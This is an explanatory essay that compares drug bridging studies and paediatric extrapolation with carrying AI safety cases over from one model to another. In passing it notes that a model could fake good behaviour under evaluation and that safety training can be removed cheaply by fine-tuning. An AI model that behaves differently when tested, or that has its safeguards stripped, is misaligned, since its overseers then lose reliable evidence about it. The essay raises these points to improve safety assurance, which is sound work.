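# Drug bridging studies and the transfer of AI safety cases between models

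## Safety cases and the problem of a changed model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Nuclear operators and railways have written them for decades, and AI developers have recently started. In drug regulation, a bridging study is a limited study in a new setting that tests whether existing data apply there, so that a company need not repeat all its trials. Drug regulators have detailed rules on when a bridging study is enough, but AI regulators have very few such rules, although AI models change far more often than drugs.

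Suppose a developer has a full safety case for model A, which it sells as a general assistant, and now wants to release three more models. The first is a fine-tune of A, made by training A further on a smaller body of data, in this case an insurer's correspondence. The second, B, is A's successor, which the developer pretrained from scratch on more data and which is better at most tasks. The third, C, is about A's size and was trained on much the same text, but with a different objective. Its training rewarded finishing long tasks without help, while A's rewarded answers that people rated highly. Retesting all three from the beginning would be slow and expensive, but releasing them on the strength of A's safety case would assume that the case still holds for them, which is in doubt. To reuse some of A's evidence and retest the rest, the developer needs a rule for deciding which evidence still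 holds for each new model.

### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The regulator set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to argue that it met them. Other British industries followed, mostly after accidents of their own. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that the method works, and that without the right attitude it can become a paperwork exercise.

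In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that the model cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence, such as test results, establishes the facts, and the argument explains why those facts justify the claim. The case holds only within a context of use, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call the scope in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They write that the scope should specify the model, who can access it and how, how long the case stays valid, and which later changes the case already allows for.

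A developer can use that list of changes to allow for new versions in advance. The sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model), and for further training that uses up to 10 per cent of the computing power spent on pretraining. If a new version exceeds the buffer, the developer must write a new case. The sample case is an argument from inability, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A buffer measured in computing power suits that argument, since capability tends to grow with training. But it does not cover a fine-tune that makes A more willing to help with harm without making it more capable. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a model's safety training can be removed with a few hundred examples and a few hundred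 dollars of computing, which is far inside any such buffer.

How much of a safety case lapses when the model changes depends on what its claims are about. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out numbered claims for a hypothetical assistant. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold T. Several of the supporting claims are about people. One is that the red team (testers whose job is to get round the safeguards) is more competent than the average novice who would attempt misuse. Another is that the test requests resemble what such novices would ask. A third is that if risk starts climbing towards the threshold, the developer will bring it down within a month. None of these claims is specific to A, and on their face they would also apply to the fine-tune, B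 and C.

Other claims are only about A. One is that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along a single known pathway. If B can help experts too, that claim is false of B, and the claims about novices and red teams, though still true, no longer cover the danger. So a change of model can undermine even the parts of a safety case that don't mention the model.

The evidence divides in a similar way into capability evidence, which shows what a model can do, and propensity evidence, which shows what it tends to do. Both come from tests on one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and strictly speaking both stop being valid when those numbers change. But the change may affect one more than the other. C may have nearly the same abilities as A but quite different habits. One propensity claim in the example is that the model behaves in tests as it will in use and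 is not faking good behaviour under evaluation. This claim is especially important because, if it is false for C, every other behavioural result on C is suspect.

Safeguard evidence varies in how well it transfers from A to B. Refusal training changes the weights, so any further training can disturb it. Identity checks on users sit outside the model, and Clymer and colleagues remark that the developer need evaluate a given set of checks only once, so this evidence could pass to B unchanged. Classifiers that screen questions and answers also run separately, but B may phrase a dangerous answer in ways that were absent from the A outputs used to tune the classifier. Deployment evidence covers who uses the model, what they use it for, and how closely the developer monitors it, so it can go out of date even if the weights don't change.

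The developer in the example also updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly found vulnerabilities, so even A's safety case already relies on evidence carrying over from one day's version to the next. Companies that build on someone else's model have even less control because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may update it without notice. In 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute was cautious about successors such as B. Its *Safety cases at AISI* calls experience with less capable models "helpful but insufficient", because many of the details will differ.

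### What drug trials establish

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs and the European Commission then authorises them. Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews drugs for the health ministry. All three agencies take part in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines, including E5, which covers bridging studies.

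A new drug goes through discovery, preclinical research, clinical research, agency review and post-market monitoring. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists these stages in asking how approval might work for AI. Clinical trials usually begin with a few dozen volunteers, to find doses that people tolerate, and end with randomised comparisons in hundreds or thousands of patients. By then the company has shown that the drug, at stated doses, does more good than harm on average in the kind of patient who enrolled.

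It has shown much less about rare harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a given side effect, the highest true rate *p* that still fits the data at 95 per cent confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. A side effect that none of 3,000 patients suffered could therefore still affect one patient in a thousand. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective for AI is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Showing this by observation alone would take some 30 million years without such an event, so an AI safety case has to reason from what the model can do and what would prevent it from causing harm.

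Pharmacokinetics is what the body does to the drug: how it absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes it. The outcome is exposure, which researchers usually measure as concentration in the blood over time. Pharmacodynamics is what the drug does to the body. Dose-response describes how the effects, wanted and unwanted, change with the dose. A common curve, in terms of concentration, is

E = Emax × C / (EC50 + C)

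where E is the effect, C the concentration, Emax the largest effect the drug can have, and EC50 the concentration that gives half of it. Far above EC50 the curve is almost flat, and a patient with 20 per cent more drug in the blood will hardly notice. Far below it, the effect rises nearly in step with the concentration.

Much extrapolation in medicine relies on separating how a dose produces a blood concentration from how that concentration affects the patient. If a new group of patients reaches the same concentrations as the old one, and there is good reason to think that a given concentration has the same effect in both, then researchers can apply the old outcome data to the new group. AI models have no agreed equivalent of blood concentration, a measurement that comes between what the developer changes and how the model behaves.

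### Three changes to a drug, and their possible counterparts

Drug regulators deal with three broad kinds of change. The table pairs each with the AI change it most resembles. These pairings are conjectures, which are tested in later sections.

| Change to the drug | What stays the same | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| New patients | The product | Model A with its weights untouched, but new users, languages or tools |
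| New formulation or manufacturing process | The active substance, as far as tests can show | A fine-tune or compressed copy of A |
| New compound | At most the chemical family or the target in the body | Successor B, or model C with its different objective |

The middle row looks the weakest. A new tablet coating doesn't change the active molecule, but a fine-tune changes the weights that produce the behaviour, so the fine-tune may belong a row lower. The last row groups B and C together, although B differs from A mostly in capability and C mostly in propensity.

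European law already has to decide when a changed AI system counts as a new one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a certified high-risk system legally creates a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Deciding what counts as substantial is harder. In a study for the European Commission's research centre on when an altered general-purpose model becomes a new one, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues stress that it is difficult to set a threshold of behavioural change. They suggest experiments to test whether easily measured quantities, such as the amount of fine-tuning, predict such change.

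### How far anyone has proposed bridging rules for AI

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out set of bridging rules for general-purpose AI models. These rules would specify which evidence still applies after a given change, what limited study would confirm that it does, and how large a difference from the reference model is acceptable.

The drug analogy is common. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA for principles of oversight for the most capable foundation models. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called in October 2026 for an FDA-style approval system. But approving new products is only part of drug regulation, and it doesn't settle what a developer must do when it changes a product that has already been approved. The closest rule now in operation is a provision in the EU's Code of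 Practice for general-purpose AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" is exempt from some duties to publish safety summaries.

The simplest published rule, given in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, is that an evaluation stays valid until the next update, when evaluators test again. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) formalize this idea in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*. A signed test result remains valid for a new release only if digital fingerprints of everything the test is supposed to depend on still match. Changing a single weight therefore invalidates every test that ran the model, so these results would carry over to neither the insurer's fine-tune nor C. The rule allows equivalences, such as ignoring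 a formatting change in a settings file, if the policy states them openly and reviewers can challenge them. A bridging rule would be an equivalence of this kind, but far harder to justify.

Even strict matching misses some changes when the list of dependencies is incomplete. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning pipelines. Reusing results according to the declared dependencies avoided rerunning 83.4 per cent of the computation steps. But in 3.3 per cent of the changes, it reused the result of a step whose code or settings had changed, and this happened at least once in 31 per cent of the pipelines. Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence, were the most vulnerable to this error.

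*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a checklist more than a rule. Two sound studies form a sound chain of reasoning only if the end of one matches the start of the next in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence bridges the mismatch. For the fine-tune, B and C, the object has changed by definition, so the developer must provide bridging evidence every time. Reynolds leaves what evidence would suffice to be decided case by case.

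The closest parallel to a drug bridging study is a method for testing medical AI models that do one narrow job. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for software that flags high-risk patients for extra care. When an updated model replaces one that has been through a trial, researchers run the new model on the old trial's patients. They reuse the outcome data for patients whom both models flag, and the new trial recruits mainly people whom only the new model flags. In simulated breast-screening trials, this cut enrolment by 46.6 per cent. The method assumes that patients, outcome measures and treatment are comparable across the two trials, and that doctors respond to a flag in the same way whichever model raised it.

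How much trial data carries over to a new model depends heavily on what the old and new models learned to predict. One team built three models from the same collection of mammograms. The newest and one earlier model predicted cancer risk, and the third predicted breast density. Of the 5 per cent of scans that the newest model ranked riskiest, the earlier cancer-risk model also picked out 46.6 per cent, while the density model picked out 2.5 per cent. Chance alone would give 5 per cent. The density model is a small-scale version of C, and its trial data would have been nearly useless for the newest model, even though the same team built both from the same mammograms.

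In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) try to do without the second trial. They use an earlier model's trial to derive upper and lower bounds on a new model's effect. One of their assumptions is that the same alert from a more accurate model never leaves a patient worse off. A trial of two or more models can show that this assumption is false, so they recommend testing several versions at once. A developer preparing A's safety case could also test several versions and learn early which results change when the training changes. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) extends the method to take into account whether the new model would have been right about each patient in the old trial.

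All three medical methods work because the output is a simple label and a clinician acts on it. A general assistant writes open-ended text and may act by itself, so two versions rarely give the same output even to the same request. Chen and Oberst also show a limit to reusing old trial data. Suppose the trial's model raised an alert above a certain risk score and the update lowers that cut-off. Nobody in the trial with a score between the two cut-offs received an alert, so the trial has no data on how alerts affect them, and the bounds for those patients widen to the best and worst possible outcomes. There is likewise no data from A on anything that B can do and A could not.

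## A drug in new patients: bridging studies and extrapolation to children

When a company takes an existing drug to a new country, the drug stays the same and only the patients and their doctors change. Until the late 1990s, regulators often made the company repeat all or much of its trial programme. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), known as E5, recommended accepting the foreign data instead, with a bridging study where one is needed. E5 originally covered moves between the European Union, Japan and the United States. It is advisory, and the American version, FDA's *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), stated that it bound neither the agency nor the public.

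The pairing for new patients is the least strained of the three AI pairings in the earlier table, because the product is the same in both cases.

### Completeness comes before similarity

A regulator following E5 first checks whether the foreign data meet the standards it applies to domestic data. The company must have described the drug's pharmacokinetics, pharmacodynamics, dose-response, effectiveness and safety in the foreign population. Its trials must have used control treatments, diagnostic criteria and endpoints (the outcomes used to judge a drug) that the regulator accepts. The company must also supply pharmacokinetic data from a population relevant to the new region, though it may recruit these people abroad.

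If data are missing, the company runs ordinary trials to supply them. It might need to study patients with kidney disease, for instance, or compare its drug with the treatment local doctors use. It can often design such a trial to serve as the bridging study too.

A data package must be complete before regulators ask whether it extrapolates, because a bridging study can show that a result holds in new patients but can't fix a trial that measured the wrong thing. By analogy, an AI regulator would have to decide whether A's safety case meets current standards before asking whether it also covers new users.

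### What makes a drug sensitive

The regulator next considers how likely the drug is to act differently in the new population. ICH calls the possible causes "ethnic factors", though they include more than ethnicity. Intrinsic factors are characteristics of the patients themselves, such as genes, age, weight and the state of the liver and kidneys. Extrinsic factors come from their surroundings and include diet, smoking, climate, medical practice, how reliably patients take their pills, and how doctors design and run trials. A drug can therefore give different results in two countries with genetically similar populations.

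In an appendix, ICH lists properties that make a drug more or less sensitive to these factors. It doesn't explain most of them, so the right-hand column below gives the usual pharmacological reason.

| Less sensitive | More sensitive | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pharmacokinetics | Non-linear pharmacokinetics | If exposure rises in proportion to dose, small differences between people stay small. If it rises faster, they can become large. |
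| Flat effect curve at the usual dose | Steep effect curve | On a flat curve, a different blood concentration has nearly the same effect. |
| Wide range of useful doses | Narrow range | A wide range leaves room for people who end up with more or less drug than intended. |
| Little metabolism, or several pathways | Heavy metabolism, especially by one pathway | Where one pathway is slow or blocked, others can take over, if there are others. |
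| | Breakdown by enzymes that vary genetically | Slow and fast versions of an enzyme can be common in one population and rare in another. |
| | Taken as a prodrug, which the body must convert into its active form | People who convert it slowly get less of the active drug. |
| High bioavailability (the share of a dose that reaches the blood) | Low or very variable bioavailability | A meal can't do much to a drug that is 90 per cent absorbed, but it could double the exposure from one that is 10 per cent absorbed. |
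| Little binding to blood proteins | | Only unbound drug acts, so if nearly all of it is bound, a small change in binding greatly changes the amount that is free. |
| Few interactions with drugs, diet or disease | Likely use alongside many other drugs | Prescribing habits, food and common illnesses differ between countries. |
| Acts locally, not through the bloodstream | | Differences in how bodies process the drug matter less. |
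| Little potential for misuse | High potential for misuse, as with painkillers and tranquillisers | Misuse depends on local habits and controls. |

The slope of the effect curve from the previous section affects how much a drop in concentration reduces the effect. Suppose that EC50, the concentration that gives half the maximum effect, is 10 units. A patient at 100 units gets 91 per cent of the maximum effect, and a patient at 80 units still gets 89 per cent. A patient at 5 units gets 33 per cent, and a patient at 4 units gets 29 per cent. The concentration drops by a fifth in both pairs, but the effect falls by about 2 per cent of its value in the first pair and 14 per cent in the second.

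ICH gives the properties no weights and warns that no single property predicts sensitivity on its own. It calls the amount of bridging a drug needs "ultimately a matter of judgement". A company can use the list to make that judgement before it collects data in the new region, and ICH advises doing so during early trials. Regulators also look at related drugs. If they have already approved other members of the class at doses close to those used abroad, they have some reason to expect the next one to behave similarly.

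### How much bridging evidence

A company may not need a bridging study if its drug is insensitive to ethnic factors and the two regions practise medicine and run trials in similar ways. It may also not need one for a sensitive drug if the regions are ethnically similar and doctors have enough experience with related drugs to know that the class behaves similarly in both. Regulators who are new to foreign data may still ask for a study of an insensitive drug, though ICH hoped in 1998 that they would do so less as they gained experience.

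A sensitive drug needs more evidence when it goes to an ethnically different population. If medical practice is similar and the drug class is familiar, a controlled study of a pharmacological endpoint can be enough. Such an endpoint is a measurable effect that researchers think reflects the drug's activity, such as how strongly it blocks a receptor. If researchers also measure blood concentrations in the study, they can see whether a weaker effect than expected came from less drug in the blood or from a weaker response to the same amount.

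A controlled clinical trial is usually necessary when there are doubts about the dose, the regulator has little experience of accepting trials from the foreign region, medical practice or the conduct of trials differs, or the drug class is unfamiliar. Of these reasons, only doubts about the dose necessarily concern the patients' bodies. Even a completely insensitive drug could need a clinical trial because doctors in the new region routinely prescribe something else alongside it. The trial can be shorter than the original ones or use a validated surrogate, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. One successful trial should normally be enough.

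Safety may need a separate study, because a bridging trial designed to test effectiveness can be too small or too short to measure side effects, and sometimes there is no bridging trial. ICH recommends considering a safety study if the foreign data contain a worrying case of a serious side effect, or if doctors abroad may report side effects differently. It estimates that roughly 300 patients are needed to assess serious events that affect about 1 per cent of patients, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule. A company that is especially worried can run a small safety study before the main bridging trial, so that fewer patients face the risk if serious harms prove common.

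### Four possible results

If dose-response, safety and effectiveness all look similar in the new region, the regulator can apply the foreign data there.

Sometimes patients in the new region need a different dose to get much the same benefit and side effects. The foreign data can often still apply, with an adjusted dose, if the company can justify the adjustment. The usual justification is pharmacokinetic. For a drug taken regularly, the average concentration in the blood is

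C = F × D / CL

where F is the share of each dose that reaches the blood, D the amount taken per hour and CL the clearance, the volume of blood from which the body removes the drug each hour. If clearance is 40 per cent lower in the new population, the old dose gives a concentration 1.67 times as high, and 60 per cent of the old dose restores the original one. The company can then reuse the outcome data.

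This reasoning fails if the new patients respond differently to the same concentration. If their EC50 is twice as high for the benefit but unchanged for a side effect, doubling the concentration would restore the benefit but cause more of the side effect than the original patients had. ICH therefore advises that a pharmacokinetic difference may need only a new dose, while a difference in response generally calls for a controlled trial with clinical endpoints. Its example of a difference in response is the weaker effect of ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, in Black patients.

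After either of the other two results, the company may need more data. If the study supports effectiveness but includes too few patients to confirm the pattern of side effects, the company may have to collect more safety data. If the study fails to confirm safety and effectiveness, the company needs further clinical data, possibly from full confirmatory trials, and the bridging study has saved it little work.

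### Carbamazepine: a harm that bridging could miss

Carbamazepine is an epilepsy drug that American doctors were prescribing decades before E5. In rare cases it causes Stevens-Johnson syndrome or toxic epidermal necrolysis, which make the skin blister and detach and can be fatal. According to the US label, the rate is 1 to 6 per 10,000 new users in mainly white countries and about ten times higher in some Asian countries.

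In 2004 researchers in Taiwan found the main reason. All 44 of their patients with carbamazepine-induced Stevens-Johnson syndrome carried HLA-B\*15:02, a variant of a gene that helps the immune system recognise foreign material. Only 3 of 101 patients who tolerated the drug carried it. In 2007 the FDA recommended testing for the variant before treatment in patients with ancestry from populations where it is common.

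This danger would have been hard to find with the sensitivity list, which covers enzymes that break drugs down but not immune genes. A trial of 300 patients could not have found it reliably either. At the historical Taiwanese rate of about 0.23 per cent of new users, there would be 0.7 cases among 300 patients on average, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.0023)³⁰⁰, or about 50 per cent.

The choice of country would have mattered even more. HLA-B\*15:02 is common among Han Chinese, Thais and Malays but rare in Japan and Korea. E5 recommends comparing a drug's pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics in three broad racial groups, one of them "Asian", and Japan was the only Asian country among the three original ICH regions. A large bridging study in Japan could have shown no problem and falsely reassured doctors in Taipei or Bangkok.

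The solution was to test individuals for the gene. In a Taiwanese study published in 2011, doctors screened 4,877 people who were about to take carbamazepine and gave a different treatment to the 7.7 per cent who carried the variant. At the historical rate, about ten of the participants would have developed the skin disease, but none did. The study compared them with past patients rather than a randomised control group, but zero cases against an expected ten is unlikely to be due to chance. If nearly all cases occur in carriers, a carrier's risk is about 0.23 / 7.7, or 3 per cent, so most carriers would have tolerated the drug. A negative test doesn't remove all risk, since another variant, HLA-A\*31:01, is linked to carbamazepine reactions in Japanese and European patients.

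An AI model could in principle have a similar fault that causes harm in only one language, or to only one kind of user, and barely changes the model's average test score. The carbamazepine case suggests that retesting the model with "new users" would help only if they included the affected ones.

### From bridging to trials in several regions

Japan and Taiwan have been among the main users of bridging. Companies in Taiwan can ask the regulator whether a drug needs a local study, and the regulator has waived more studies than it has required. In Japan, bridging studies led regulators to accept foreign trials for many drugs already sold elsewhere, but this route was slow because companies normally finished their foreign programme before running the Japanese study. Harpreet Singh, then director of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, called this a sequential strategy that "delayed access to important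 drugs" (Singh (2022), in *FDA Opening Remarks*).

ICH's *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017), known as E17, moves the comparison between populations into the original trial. The company enrols patients in several regions at once under one protocol, estimates the drug's overall effect, and then checks whether the effect is consistent across regions, which ICH defines as having no clinically relevant differences. ICH expects such trials generally to become the preferred option for drugs intended for several markets. Bridging remains available for regions outside the trial.

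The trial's main weakness is the small number of patients in each region. If a region supplies a share *f* of the patients, the uncertainty of its estimate is roughly 1/√*f* times that of the overall result. A region with a tenth of the patients has about 3.2 times the uncertainty, so its result can look very different from the rest by chance alone. Requiring a statistically significant result in each region would make the trial unmanageably large, and ICH advises against it. ICH recommends a balance between recruiting in proportion to the number of patients each region has, which is quick, and recruiting equally from every region, which makes differences easier to detect. Companies can also pool regions chosen in advance for their similarity, such as Canada and the United States.

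ICH says that region is only a stand-in for the factors that actually alter a drug's effect, some of which may be unknown. If a drug works better in severe disease, and one region enrols sicker patients, the drug will seem to work better in that region. A company that has recorded severity can identify it as the cause. It can also group patients from different countries by a shared trait, such as a gene variant, and analyse them together. If the relevant gene had been known, such grouping would have suited carbamazepine far better than a comparison of countries.

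Japan used to expect companies to run an early safety trial in Japanese volunteers before Japanese patients joined a multi-regional trial. Since December 2023, the health ministry has in principle not required this trial if existing data show that the planned dose is acceptably safe for Japanese participants. The company must still look for reasons to expect Japanese participants to respond differently, and a drug with a narrow safety range, for example, may need the early trial.

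### Sintilimab: similar patients are not enough

In February 2022 the FDA asked its cancer advisers about sintilimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours by blocking PD-1, a protein that holds immune cells back. Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent wanted to sell it in the United States for a common type of lung cancer. Their main evidence was ORIENT-11, a trial conducted entirely in China. Mezher (2022) reported in *FDA officials, advisors cast doubt on foreign-only clinical strategy* that the meeting centred on whether data from a single foreign country could apply to American patients, rather than on the usual balance of benefits and risks.

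ORIENT-11 had met its goal. It randomised 397 patients to chemotherapy plus either sintilimab or a placebo. The median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months without. The hazard ratio was 0.48, meaning that sintilimab roughly halved the rate of progression or death.

American regulations allow approval on foreign data alone if the data apply to the US population and US medical practice, if competent investigators ran the studies, and if the FDA can validate the data, by inspection if necessary. Singh argued that ORIENT-11 fell short mainly on the requirement that the data apply to US medical practice. Before the trial enrolled its first patient, the FDA had approved pembrolizumab, another PD-1 drug, for use with chemotherapy in the same disease. Pembrolizumab had cut the death rate by about half in its trial. ORIENT-11 therefore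 compared sintilimab with a treatment that American doctors had largely abandoned. It also didn't formally test whether patients lived longer, although such a test had become the usual American standard. Any later comparison of survival would be hard to interpret, because 47 per cent of the placebo patients eventually switched to sintilimab.

The companies replied that Chinese and American clinical practice were similar, and that sintilimab had similar pharmacokinetics, effectiveness and safety in both groups. They offered to run a further study of 150 patients in the United States, Europe and China, which would compare how often tumours shrank at two doses of sintilimab. This looks like a bridging study, but it had no pembrolizumab group, so it could not have resolved the FDA's main objection. The Cancer Letter's *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China* (2022) reports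 that the advisers voted 14 to 1 for more trials before any decision, and that nobody had consulted the FDA about the initial development plan. OncLive's *ODAC Votes Against Frontline Sintilimab* lists the lack of pembrolizumab in ORIENT-11 among the advisers' reasons. The FDA rejected the application the following month.

The objection about the control group is convincing and doesn't depend on ethnicity. In E5's terms the package failed the completeness check, so even proof that Chinese and American patients respond identically would not have made it adequate. The FDA's case for a biological difference was much weaker. It noted that the ORIENT-11 patients were younger than American patients, smoked less and were more often male, and that the impact of body weight and herbal medicines was unknown. That is a reason to want data, but it doesn't show that the Chinese result would fail to hold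 in American patients.

Singh also argued that E5 was not intended for "me too" drugs, meaning close relatives of drugs already on sale, because they don't address an unmet need. The text of E5 contains no such limit, and it treats familiarity with a drug's class as a reason to ask for less bridging data. The FDA's real point was that, with several good PD-1 drugs available, American patients would lose little by waiting for better evidence, so it saw no reason to be flexible. That is a sensible consideration, but it isn't evidence about whether the data extrapolate.

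### From adults to children

Children are harder to study than adults. Parents have to consent for them, some diseases are rare in children, and giving a sick child a placebo may be unethical if an effective drug exists. Extrapolating from adult data spares children unnecessary trials, but their bodies differ from adults' in ways that keep changing as they grow.

ICH's *Pediatric Extrapolation* (E11A, 2024) explains how to decide what carries over from adults to children. The European version, EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), took effect in January 2025. The company first compares the disease, the drug's pharmacology, and the response to treatment in adults and children. It reviews everything already known about them, including results from related drugs and animal studies, and writes down what remains uncertain. It then designs studies to resolve those uncertainties.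 If the results contradict an assumption, the company revises the comparison and the plan.

A disease may be similar in adults and children only in some of its forms. Most causes of heart failure differ between the two groups, but dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both, so researchers can extrapolate adult data on that form to children. Differences in pharmacology can rule out extrapolation. If babies lack a receptor for their first six months, a drug that acts only on that receptor will not work in them during that time at any dose. Adults and children may also need different endpoints, since infants cannot do a six-minute walk test. A biological marker that tracks benefit in both groups can then link the two sets of results.

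Regulators used to sort cases into full, partial and no extrapolation. ICH dropped these categories in E11A because similarity is a matter of degree. The possible studies now range from matching children's drug exposure to that of adults, to studies of exposure and effect, to trials without a control group, to full randomised trials. In a few cases where the existing data are very good, a company may need no new data in children.

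Of the approaches to extrapolation, exposure matching relies most on adult results. The company chooses a measure of exposure linked to the benefit, works out the range that is effective in adults, and finds doses that put children in the same range. The best measure may depend on the purpose. Total exposure over time, or the lowest concentration between doses, may track benefit, while the peak concentration may track side effects. ICH wants companies to set the measure and the acceptable range in advance, but in the past they seldom did. *Exposure Matching for Extrapolation of Efficacy* found that only 7 of 86 paediatric trials had a predefined boundary. Average total exposure in the children ranged from 0.36 to 3.6 times the adult level.

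Matching pharmacokinetics do not always predict a trial's result. Lynne Yao, who directed the FDA's paediatric division, has described a series of migraine trials in adolescents whose pharmacokinetics were statistically comparable to adults'. Most failed because the researchers had not allowed for how differently adolescents' headaches resolve. A successful trial of rizatriptan avoided this problem by randomising in two steps, so that it could study only those placebo patients whose headache persisted after two hours. The drugs in the failed trials may also have worked in adolescents, but the trials were unable to show it.

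Yao's other example is four drugs for children with bladder problems caused by nerve damage. Only oxybutynin proved effective. Companies had based the doses of the other three on adult trials in overactive bladder, a different condition, and the children had lower exposures than the adults. Either problem could explain the failures.

### How often the FDA has extrapolated effectiveness

*Extrapolation of adult data and other data in pediatric drug-development programs* (Dunne et al., 2011) reviewed 166 products for which companies submitted paediatric studies to the FDA between 1998 and 2008, and found that the agency had extrapolated effectiveness for 137 of them (82.5 per cent). Burckart's *Pediatric Extrapolation in FDA Submissions* breaks down how much work remained after extrapolation.

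| Extrapolation of effectiveness | What the FDA asked for in children | Products |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two controlled trials plus pharmacokinetic data | 19 |
| None (cancer drugs) | Trials in stages, stopping if there is no response | 10 |
| Partial | One controlled trial large enough to test effectiveness, plus pharmacokinetic data | 67 |
| Partial | One less demanding trial, controlled or not, plus pharmacokinetic data | 20 |
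| Partial | Studies of exposure and response, plus safety data | 26 |
| Complete | Pharmacokinetic and safety data | 10 |
| Complete | Safety data only | 14 |

Nearly half of the 137 products still needed a controlled trial large enough to test effectiveness, so for them extrapolation meant one such trial instead of possibly two. Safety data from children were always needed, even with complete extrapolation.

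Sixty-one per cent of the products with some extrapolation gained a new use in children or an extension to a new age group, compared with 34 per cent of the rest. Extrapolation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the FDA extrapolates when it already has good reason to think that a drug will work in children, and such drugs should succeed more often anyway.

The practice has since shifted towards complete extrapolation. *Pediatric Efficacy Extrapolation in Drug Development* (2023) reports that the share of drugs with complete extrapolation rose from 34 per cent between 2009 and 2014 to 51 per cent between 2015 and 2020, while partial extrapolation fell from 29 to 23 per cent and no extrapolation from 37 to 26 per cent. *Recent Use of Pediatric Extrapolation in Pediatric Drug Development in US* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers nearly the same recent period but classes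 only 24 per cent as complete and 40 per cent as partial. Much of this gap comes from the totals. Both reviews found about 64 complete cases, but the first included 125 drugs and the second 265 products, so they differ on which other products to count.

Evidence from several drugs can replace a trial requirement for a whole class, as it did for epilepsy drugs. The FDA used to require controlled trials in children for every new drug against partial onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. Its researchers then pooled trial data on eight drugs approved for both adults and children. *Extrapolation of Efficacy from Adults to Pediatric Patients* compares exposures at the approved doses, responses to placebo, and the relation between exposure and the reduction in seizures. These were similar enough in adults and children that the FDA stopped requiring separate effectiveness trials in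 children.

The FDA widened the age range for extrapolation in stages. *Drugs for Treatment of Partial Onset Seizures* (2018), a draft guidance, covered children from the age of 4. The 2019 version lowered this to 2 years and the 2024 revision to one month. The evidence for the youngest children is less direct, because the original analysis of exposure and response covered only those aged 4 and older. The extension to infants relies largely on their seizures looking similar to those of older patients and arising in a similar way, together with trials that enrolled some children as young as one month. The guidance doesn't apply to other kinds of seizure. The FDA's judgment that the disease is similar in adults and children also excluded children whose partial seizures come with severe childhood syndromes such as Lennox-Gastaut.

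Similarly, according to *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval*, the FDA decided after a 2019 workshop that pharmacokinetic studies could satisfy its paediatric requirements for juvenile arthritis that affects many joints. Effectiveness would be extrapolated from adults with rheumatoid arthritis.

### Why safety needs more evidence than effectiveness

Regulators have been far more reluctant to extrapolate safety. Burckart's slides from about a decade ago state that "Pediatric Safety is Not Extrapolated", and cite HIV drugs whose side effects occurred at different rates in adults and children. Yao (2020) said only that safety "cannot be fully extrapolated". In E11A, ICH acknowledges that regulators generally considered the practice unacceptable in the past, but now allows it in some circumstances.

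The reluctance makes sense because a drug usually produces its benefit through one known mechanism, which researchers can check for in children, but it can cause harm through many, including some that exist only in a growing body. Corticosteroids, for example, slow growth in children whose bones are still lengthening, an effect that no trial in adults could have revealed.

Under E11A, a company may extrapolate safety if what it knows about the drug's actual and potential harms in the reference population is relevant to the children it wants to treat. It has to compare the expected exposure and length of treatment in the two groups, look for effects on and off the drug's intended target that could matter at a particular age, and check for other differences, such as the use of other medicines, that might make a side effect worse. The reference population can include children who took the drug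 for another disease, or adolescents whose results may inform its use in younger children. If the dosing and effectiveness studies already provide enough safety data from children, the company need not collect more before approval.

ICH advises considering additional data from children when the drug is a new substance in a new class, when there are known age-related concerns, when adults suffered a serious harm that would be especially important in children, or when the gap between helpful and harmful exposure is narrow. Some of these data, particularly on growth and other long-term effects, can come after approval. ICH also discourages setting arbitrary patient numbers and wants the company to justify the size of its safety data on clinical grounds.

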